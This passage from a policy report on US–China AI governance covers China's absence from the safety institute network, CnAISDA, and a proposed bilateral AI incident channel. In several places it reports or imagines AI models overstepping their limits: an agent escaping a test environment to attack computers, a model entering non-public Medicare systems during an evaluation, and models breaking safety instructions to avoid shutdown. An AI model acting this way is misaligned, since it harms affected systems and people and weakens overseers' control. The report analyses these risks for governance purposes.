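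The lack of an institute therefore cannot fully explain China's absence. Several state-linked Chinese bodies already did similar work, and the hosts could have invited one of them, but Elmgren and Guest report that China received no invitation. In September 2024 Raimondo had not ruled out Chinese participation, saying that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists" (ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*). Individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

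There is some evidence that China was reluctant too. Chinese representatives went to Seoul but did not sign the statement that proposed the network, though it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Elmgren and Guest suggest that Beijing also feared the embarrassment of copying a Western model to join a Western-led network and then being refused. Meanwhile, Chinese institutions were competing to be the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local body, and the one in Beijing, which shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", hosted a meeting with Britain's institute in October 2024.

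DigiChina mentions all three explanations and concludes that the back story remains unclear. None of these accounts describes a formal approach to China or a Chinese application. The lack of an invitation is the best-documented reason for China's absence in 2024, but it does not show whether China would have accepted one.

China announced a counterpart to the safety institutes in February 2025, so the lack of a suitable body has since become a weaker explanation for its absence from the network. But the network still had the same ten members when it changed its name that December, and India, which had announced its own institute in January 2025, was not among them either. China may therefore still be outside partly because the network has not reopened its membership, although India would presumably find it easier to join if the network did.

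### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The new Chinese body is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

They credit a small group of well-connected people. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Some members of the group had been warning about catastrophic risks for years. The British and American institutes, created in late 2023, gave them a model, and in July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to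 supervise AI safety. Several groups then tried to become the national institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent it.

The government avoided choosing among them. CnAISDA, which made its debut beside the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- four research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
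- two bodies linked to the industry ministry: CAICT, which launched the evaluation initiative at the ITU, and the China Center for Information Industry Development

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. It can also advise the government but does not test models itself. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by the Carnegie researchers, found that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own months after its launch. Its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* dismissed it as a loose network with no secretariat rather than a concrete organisation.

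This criticism is fair, but it would not be a good reason to keep China out of the network. Canada and France, both founding members, also spread their institutes' work across existing organisations. CnAISDA's members also have technical experience. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published tests of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software that Britain's institute developed. CAICT runs safety assessments for which Chinese companies can register their models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

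CnAISDA's more important difference from a government testing institute is its authority. Chinese regulations already require companies to assess generative AI services, but mainly for politically sensitive content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs an algorithm registry that Elmgren and Guest compare to a licensing regime. The regulator is not one of CnAISDA's eight members. A foreign institute that deals with CnAISDA therefore reaches some of China's best evaluators, but not the agency with the most obvious power over Chinese developers.

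CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also vague. Fu said it had government support, and an official from China's main economic planning agency later confirmed this. Singer and colleagues think the support comes mostly from a wish to take part in international discussions. Even the name varies, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

At its launch, CnAISDA proposed that the UN be the central platform for consultation and that safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice. It also proposed agreeing on danger levels at which a system would trigger an alert because it could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. That proposal is more specific about frontier risk than most of what Chinese diplomats have said at the UN. Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as proof that China will discuss such risks outside the UN.

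CnAISDA has since mostly hosted events. In July 2025 it organised the first full session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to the *Special Edition* of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024, which closely followed those made in Seoul, but DeepSeek, one of the original 17, did not join the second round. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

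At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. They discussed whether countries might recognise one another's safety standards. The organisers did not name any foreign safety institute among the participants, so the workshop may not have involved contact between CnAISDA and its counterparts.

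### The OECD's entry rules

China's absence from the OECD has much less to do with AI. The members must all agree to open accession talks with a country. Committees then compare its laws and practices with OECD standards on subjects such as bribery, investment and the environment, and the members vote again at the end. The members also expect a candidate to share their commitment to democracy, human rights and open markets. China has never begun this process, and could hardly complete it without changing its political system.

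China is the mixed case, in which both the members' conditions and its own choices keep it out. It has agencies that could take part. Since 2007 the OECD has worked closely with China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, now known as Key Partners, without giving them a vote. Brazil and Indonesia have since opened accession talks, so a Key Partner can move towards membership if it wants to and the members agree.

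The AI Principles are much easier to join, because a government outside the OECD only has to accept them formally. China has not done so, but Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have, which shows that adherents do not have to be liberal democracies.

China probably does not object to the content of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI, because the G20 principles it accepted repeat them almost word for word, including those on transparency, safety and accountability. It probably prefers the G20 version because it is a full member there and helped to approve the text. Adhering to the original would mean following the lead of an organisation in which it has no vote, and would add little in practice. Of the absences discussed here, this one looks most like a choice, but it also has the least effect on frontier risk.

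### Whether the network should admit China

The main argument for admitting China is that Chinese developers build some of the models the network was set up to study. They release the weights of many of their best models, so a weakness in one can quickly affect users and victims in other countries. Adan and colleagues call China the most notable developer of near-frontier AI outside the network. They argue that wider membership would make safety standards more consistent across countries. For example, if Chinese and American evaluators measured hacking ability in the same way, each could check the other's findings.

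Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership in the network. Core members would vote and see all shared resources, associates would join working groups and see some of the resources, and observers would contribute to particular projects. Chinese scientists, university centres or technical laboratories could join as associates or observers. The network would first have to create these tiers, since it started with only one kind of member.

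The most obvious objection to admitting China is security. An institute that tests an unreleased model may learn about its design or discover techniques that bring out more of its abilities. A rival could use either to build stronger systems. Companies might also stop volunteering their models if they thought the results would reach Beijing, and CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access.

However, the network as a whole handles little of this material. CAISI and Britain's institute have tested unreleased models as a pair. The network publishes its guidance, so Chinese evaluators can already read it. Adan and colleagues would share methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. They list other information that members could share at low risk, such as evaluation software, lessons from setting up an institute, and definitions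 of an AI incident. These limits would protect secrets but reduce the benefit of admitting China, because an observer who saw only low-risk material would gain mainly a say in how the network writes its guidance.

Members might also become less candid if China joined. An official who would tell nine friendly governments about a failed test, or about a weakness in a domestic company's model, might not do so in front of a Chinese delegate. Separate working groups would help, but if all the frank discussions moved there, the full network would have little left to do.

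The third objection is that the United States might leave. NIST says CAISI takes part partly to counter authoritarian influence, which would be hard to reconcile with Chinese membership. If CAISI left, the network would lose the member with the best access to American developers. The US administration has worked with China in the G20 and at ISO, and has agreed to bilateral AI talks, but accepting China in a group that the United States helped to found without it would be a larger concession. For now this is the strongest argument against Chinese membership, because the network could lose more knowledge of frontier models than it gained.

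China might also decline a lesser role, such as observer, because it would rank below Kenya in a body that deals with a technology in which China is a leading power. The United States also put BAAI, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List in March 2025, which bars Americans from supplying it with technology. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear enough to discourage it.

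A single project would be a more realistic start. Adan and colleagues suggest trying out new participants in fixed-term working groups. A group on incident definitions would involve few secrets, and members could end it if they found they were giving away more than they learned.

### Three groupings for safety standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy paper, examines which countries should write which standards. It compares three groupings by how quickly they could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept their work, and how much technical expertise they would have.

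| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to and recovering from incidents |
| All members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding how models work inside) |

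Some of the ratings are debatable. SC 42 scores low on expertise because its members are general standards bodies, but safety institutes could advise them, as the paper recommends. The paper also rates a closed negotiation between two governments higher on legitimacy than an agreement among eleven signatories, which is odd. Its reason is that standards backed by the two largest AI powers would probably spread, but that concerns influence rather than legitimacy.

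The proposed division of labour is more useful than the scores. Safety thresholds depend on how much risk a society will accept, so like-minded countries should find them easier to agree on. Incident plans require less agreement about values. An American and a Chinese agency could settle whom to alert after a serious failure, and how to contain it, without agreeing on privacy or free speech. According to the paper, such plans should also build trust, and a government could work in all three groupings at once.

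The first two groupings have fared badly. The like-minded network has published general advice on running tests but no safety thresholds. The paper, which predates CnAISDA, identified American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main barrier to the second grouping, and expected a smaller forum to ease it. That suspicion has since become written US policy in the AI Action Plan. CnAISDA could at least send people to negotiate in such a forum, but it has no power to make Chinese companies follow the result.

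### Side routes for Chinese experts

Chinese specialists already work with some of the network's members outside the network, for example on the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that Britain launched after the Bletchley summit and that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Singer and colleagues record that Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, and that Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists Ng among its contributors, and Britain's institute, which coordinates the network, provides the report's secretariat. Chinese experts can therefore help describe the dangers even though China has no part in writing the network's test methods.

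Singapore has been the network member most willing to work directly with Chinese institutions. It collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from China, the United States and other countries drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Britain opened a formal AI dialogue with China the same year, according to AI Safety in China.

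The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that BAAI is closely involved. The first three meetings each produced a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists on the danger of losing control of AI or of its malicious use. In July 2025 leading scientists signed another, the Shanghai Consensus, which called for red lines for AI development. A year later Bengio, Xue and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, spoke at a safety forum in Shanghai organised by Concordia AI.

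Singer and colleagues argue that contacts like these helped create CnAISDA, and that safety ideas may spread better this way than through a treaty. There is good evidence for the first claim. CnAISDA's founders had met their foreign counterparts at Bletchley and in the dialogues, and modelled it on institutes they had seen abroad. Chinese companies then copied the Seoul commitments, and a Chinese laboratory adopted British software.

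But ideas have spread more easily than compliance, as the unfulfilled company commitments show. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, urged a new Chinese standards group to explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries, according to AI Safety in China. Scientists could work out much of the method among themselves, but only governments can agree to accept each other's results or to share what they know about an unreleased model.

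## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can also discuss AI directly, without going through an international organisation. These talks need no charter, admission rule or vote, but they last only as long as both leaders want them. Official talks on AI have so far been short and infrequent.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI risk when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

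The United States sent technology specialists to the talks, while a specialist in US relations led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, but neither delegation had much power to settle the other's complaint. The governments published separate summaries rather than a joint text, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

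The two presidents made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the commitment. It included no inspections and covered only the decision itself, so an AI system could still supply the warning or intelligence on which a president relied.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, during a round of trade negotiations.

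Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026). At first, Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (CCTV News, 2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the visit resulted in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account.

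The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese text used "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

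The difference in names is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that the model involved was not capable enough to count.

### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to discuss keeping the technology subject to human judgment. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,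 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of the APEC leaders' summit. According to Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The account includes no new AI document, no progress on the incident channel and no separate session of the dialogue.

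Bessent announced the most specific result in an American television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly in the interview, as a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

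These are different commitments. If a human must take part in any military decision that involves AI, a drone may not choose and attack a target by itself. If a human need only approve a major operation, the drone may do so once a commander has ordered the operation. The narrower version would restrict the two armed forces much less, and neither version defines "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not exercise much judgment.

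Xi's reported words about human control do not mention the armed forces, so China has not clearly confirmed either version. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding covers more military activity than the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker, because both governments published the same point about nuclear weapons in 2024.

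BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on AI safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks support this, and "minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the understanding on human control.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a separate date on 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an essay by Abiri (2026) with a caption that still described the round as due that month. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the White House had promised only an "exchange" by November, so American officials could count that conversation as the promised exchange. But if Bessent and He held a working session on incidents or testing,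 neither government seems to have published an account of it.

The presidents will have another chance to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent focused on trade when he described that meeting, and the two sides still have to settle tariff cuts and a tariff truce there.

### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another about a dangerous event and share what it knows. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and starts breaking into Chinese computers. Chinese defenders would see an attack coming from the United States, and might reasonably suspect the American government. Washington could use the channel to tell them quickly that the attack was an accident, describe how the agent works and help them stop it.

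For that to happen, the company must first notice the escape and tell its government. Officials must then decide whether the event is serious enough to report and, if it is, send a message to an office in Beijing with the authority to act on it. The Chinese recipients must decide whether to believe it. Finally, the two sides need some idea of what to do next, such as sharing technical details, shutting down the agent's servers or holding off retaliation.

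The governments have made very little of this public.

| Part of the channel | What officials have said | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a country's own models | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| Sender and receiver | Each government can alert the other directly | Which offices, and whether they work day and night |
| Content and timing | The warning should be prompt | The deadline and the information required |
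| Follow-up | Nothing specific | Whether the receiver may ask questions or expect help, and what happens if a government fails to report |

After the September session, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the main AI risks, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong outlet. He named runaway agents and non-state groups, including those operating in cyberspace. These examples cover both kinds of frontier risk, loss of control and misuse.

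They would need different triggers, though. A developer may be the first to know that its agent has escaped. But if a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital, the victim's government may find out before the developer or the Chinese government does. A rule that each side reports incidents involving its own models would work poorly in that case unless the other side could also use the channel to ask for information.

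The threshold for reporting incidents matters because they are frequent. The Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) cites a count by CLTR, a British think tank, of 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If officials reported every one, the receiving office would soon stop treating the messages as urgent. A very high threshold would make each warning credible but might delay the first one until the damage had spread.

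Huxiu reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security. If the government that sends the warning decides alone, it can call an embarrassing event minor. China wants a reciprocal arrangement and fears that the United States will define such threats alone. A written list of reportable events would reduce both problems, since neither side would have to rely entirely on the other's judgment.

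Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described a similar agenda for November in a post that Wallstreetcn republished. The two sides would first classify risks and agree on what counts as a severe loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the specific questions had to wait because there was too little time in September.

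A government also cannot warn another about a problem until a company reports it. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. But the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A similar delay would make a hotline to Beijing almost useless, even if its staff did their jobs well.

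Another recent case might fall outside the channel. Huxiu recounts a CNN report, published two days before the New York talks, about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the matter.

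If the story is accurate, no model had escaped or been misused, and the people who would have had to send a warning believed the false report until the last moment. An AI incident channel could therefore hardly have prevented the boarding, though it might have helped Washington explain its mistake afterwards if the operation had gone ahead. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those seem better suited to such a case. Huxiu suggests that the near miss prompted the AI channel, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two.

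Supporters of the channel often cite Cold War precedents. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The two centres work around the clock and exchange notices about events such as missile launches. Al-Sayed thinks the US and Chinese presidents could follow this model if they avoid its limitations.

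Arms-control agreements specified which events the nuclear centres should report, and a missile launch is fairly easy to define. An AI channel lacks this advantage. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending a notice or common understanding of how to respond. Either side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

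A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. This is a good reason to use the AI channel for routine messages and drills before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says in its full title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". Officials who already exchange minor reports every month would find it harder to ignore a serious one.

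### Why finance and trade officials lead

Choosing Bessent and He corrects the mismatch in Geneva. They are similar in seniority, already negotiate with each other, and can each take a proposal to their president. Executive Order 14409 also made Bessent's department, the Treasury, one of the lead agencies for early government access to powerful AI models.

The two governments can schedule AI talks as part of their regular trade meetings. The New York session was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, so they did not need new delegations or a separate invitation to discuss AI. Biden's officials had no comparable series of meetings where they could hold a second session after Geneva.

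The arrangement also exposes AI safety to trade disputes. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that contact would continue within the trade mechanism. If the tariff truce collapsed and the two sides cancelled a round of talks, they could lose the AI session too. A government might also ask for concessions such as lower tariffs in return for agreeing to a warning system, even though the system would benefit both countries.

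Finance ministers are also poorly placed to run the channel day to day. An official who receives a warning at night has to judge whether an escaped agent can copy itself, which networks are vulnerable and whom to alert. Cybersecurity agencies have staff for this work. Bessent and He could agree on the rules and hand the operation to such agencies, but neither government has named one. According to Huxiu, China has not made clear which part of its government would run its end.

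CAISI would be the natural American participant in talks on testing, since it could explain how it measures AI models' hacking ability and compare methods with Chinese evaluators. But none of the public statements on the dialogue gives it a role. Three senior CAISI officials are due to move to the White House, which might bring them closer to the negotiations, but they would not report to Bessent.

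China has not publicly chosen among its several possible counterparts for the dialogue either. The China AI Safety and Development Association could supply evaluators, but it cannot order a Chinese company to report an incident. The internet regulator has that kind of power but less experience with frontier risk. A workable Chinese team would probably need both the evaluators and the regulator.

Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. For example, technical staff from the two sides could compare how they record an agent's actions during a test, or try out the channel with an invented incident, without handing over a model or disclosing its weaknesses. Chan also warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even these exchanges.

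### Chip controls, copying and guardrails

Much of that distrust comes from competition over AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to slow China's progress, and China objects. Huxiu reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda for the September talks, even though trade officials were running them.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few as they tried to build their own supply. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes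 linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders parted.

Bessent argues that the two subjects are separate, because an agreement to keep humans in military decisions has nothing to do with who has the better technology. This is reasonable for incident warnings, since both countries want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, whoever is ahead. Pre-release testing is harder to separate from competition, because discussing in detail what a model can do would also show a rival how far ahead or behind it is.

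The copying dispute raises the same difficulty. On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The second model can acquire some of the first one's skills at much lower cost, even though its developer never sees the first model's weights. Companies often use the method to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing products.

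Outsiders find such copying hard to measure. The American company may see only questions from many accounts, and cannot observe what anyone later does with the answers. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one of several factors.

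The dispute could weaken the dialogue even if the governments never discuss it there. American companies that believe Chinese rivals are copying their models will be reluctant to share test results with Chinese institutes, and CAISI depends on those companies' voluntary cooperation. A Chinese company accused of copying might hesitate to report an incident if the details would reveal how it trained its model. A rule barring both governments from using incident reports as evidence in trade or copyright disputes would help, but neither has publicly proposed one.

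So far the pressures have not stopped the talks. China responded to the accusation but still attended the September session, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip measures. This suggests that both leaders want to keep the subjects separate, but the evidence is limited because the talks have not yet required a difficult concession from either of them.

Trump's views may limit the dialogue more than either dispute. When he and Xi agreed on the channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He has argued that slowing development would help China catch up. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts his repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's more measured statement that the technology must develop under human control.

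An incident channel fits Trump's position well because it does not slow any company down. An exchange of testing methods also fits, as long as companies can ignore the advice. Bessent prefers to hold the companies responsible. According to Now Finance, he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said that laboratories could slow their research at any time.

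In a Caixin essay, Abiri proposes that the next round take up a more demanding subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Trump's worry about China catching up is a good argument against the United States adopting such requirements alone, but a much weaker one against requirements that bind Chinese companies equally, since these would roughly preserve the two countries' relative positions. Each government would want proof that the other country's laboratories were complying, however, and neither has described a way to provide it.

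### The two-country format and China's UN position

Private AI talks between the two governments are in some tension with China's claim that the United Nations is the main channel. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry answered in September that China can support the UN and talk to Washington at the same time.

Guo's answer is consistent with what China has said before. At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the Chinese delegation defended the UN's role as the main channel while taking part in bilateral talks. An American warning about an escaped AI agent on Chinese networks would need to reach Beijing within hours. The UN has no emergency line for AI, and 193 governments would struggle to run one, so China gives up nothing at the UN by agreeing to receive such warnings directly.

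Critics can reply that the dialogue will go beyond emergency messages. If the two powers decide which risks are severe and how developers should test for them, they will be doing work that China says all countries should share. Other governments might then be given definitions they have little chance to change. This would resemble the "game of the rich countries" that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised in May.

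The timing partly supports the criticism. In September, Guterres proposed that the leading AI countries share safety information. Within four days, China had agreed to do so with the United States but had not publicly offered the same to the UN. The two proposals could still be compatible, since urgent warnings might go through the two-country channel and a summary might go to the UN later.

For now, China's choice does not meet the conditions for forum shopping, because the UN offers no equivalent channel. That could change if the talks with Washington produce common risk categories, which the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue are also working on. The Yuyuan Tantian post listed hearing from more countries among its aims for the talks, but did not explain how those countries would take part. China could show that it is serious about this aim by bringing any agreed categories to the UN Dialogue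 in New York in May 2027 as a draft that other governments may amend.

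## What venue choice does to cooperation on frontier risk

To reduce frontier risk together, the United States and China would have to agree on risk categories, find out which models are dangerous, warn each other when something goes wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, and check that laboratories respect any limit. These tasks need different skills and different amounts of trust, so their use of separate venues may seriously hinder one task and barely affect another.

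### Five tasks and the venues for them

For each task, the table gives the most promising venue that includes both powers.

| Task | Venue with both powers | Technical means there | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | UN Panel | Experts who review research but run no tests | Preliminary report, thematic briefs |
| Joint testing | ITU | Engineers who write test methods | Standards for testing; no known joint test of a frontier model |
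| Incident warning | US–China AI dialogue | Neither government has named the offices | An agreed channel without public rules |
| Common danger thresholds | US–China AI dialogue | None announced | None |
| Verified limits | None | None | None |

Cooperation has gone furthest on scientific assessment, probably because reviewing published research does not require anyone to share secrets. The UN Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and has since begun to issue thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

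The institutes with access to unreleased models conduct joint testing through the safety institute network, which does not include China. Admitting China would not remove two other obstacles to cooperation. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that government specialists mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also largely design the methods for judging their own models.

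The United States proposed an incident channel to China in September. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The two governments agreed on the channel within a week of the proposal.

A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. According to the Panel, leading developers already restrict models that exceed thresholds they set themselves, but they do so without standard tests or outside checks. The US government has a classified threshold for hacking ability, and the China AI Safety and Development Association has proposed international alert levels. Scientists from both countries have been more specific in unofficial talks. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a statement from talks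 in Beijing that set "red lines" against AI systems copying themselves autonomously or deceiving regulators.

BigGo Finance reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not go into a definition. Officials cannot set a threshold for superintelligence until their leaders define it.

Verified limits would be the most demanding form of cooperation. For example, the two governments might forbid developers to release models above some threshold, and each would check that the other country's laboratories complied. The two powers have come closest to this with their understandings on human control of nuclear weapons and military AI, neither of which includes inspections. The Panel considers it an open challenge even to establish that an AI system works as intended, so inspectors with full access to a laboratory might still be unable to tell whether its model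 was safe.

### What experts from both countries agree on

Specialists have reached similar conclusions despite the separate venues. The UN Panel's members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They covered both kinds of frontier risk. On loss of control, they found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which could make test results misleading.

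The Panel was less certain about misuse. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but the Panel could not yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger. It had firmer evidence on cyberattacks. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

The report represents a "broad consensus" among individual members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) contrasts the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, a procedure that takes six or seven years per cycle. When the AI Panel was negotiated, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, but richer countries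 firmly opposed this. Without that procedure, the AI Panel can report every year, but neither Washington nor Beijing has to accept what it finds.

The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, while China voted in favor. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also gave the Panel's findings full coverage. Its *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Yoshua Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This coverage suggests that Beijing did not find the warning embarrassing, though it is not a government endorsement.

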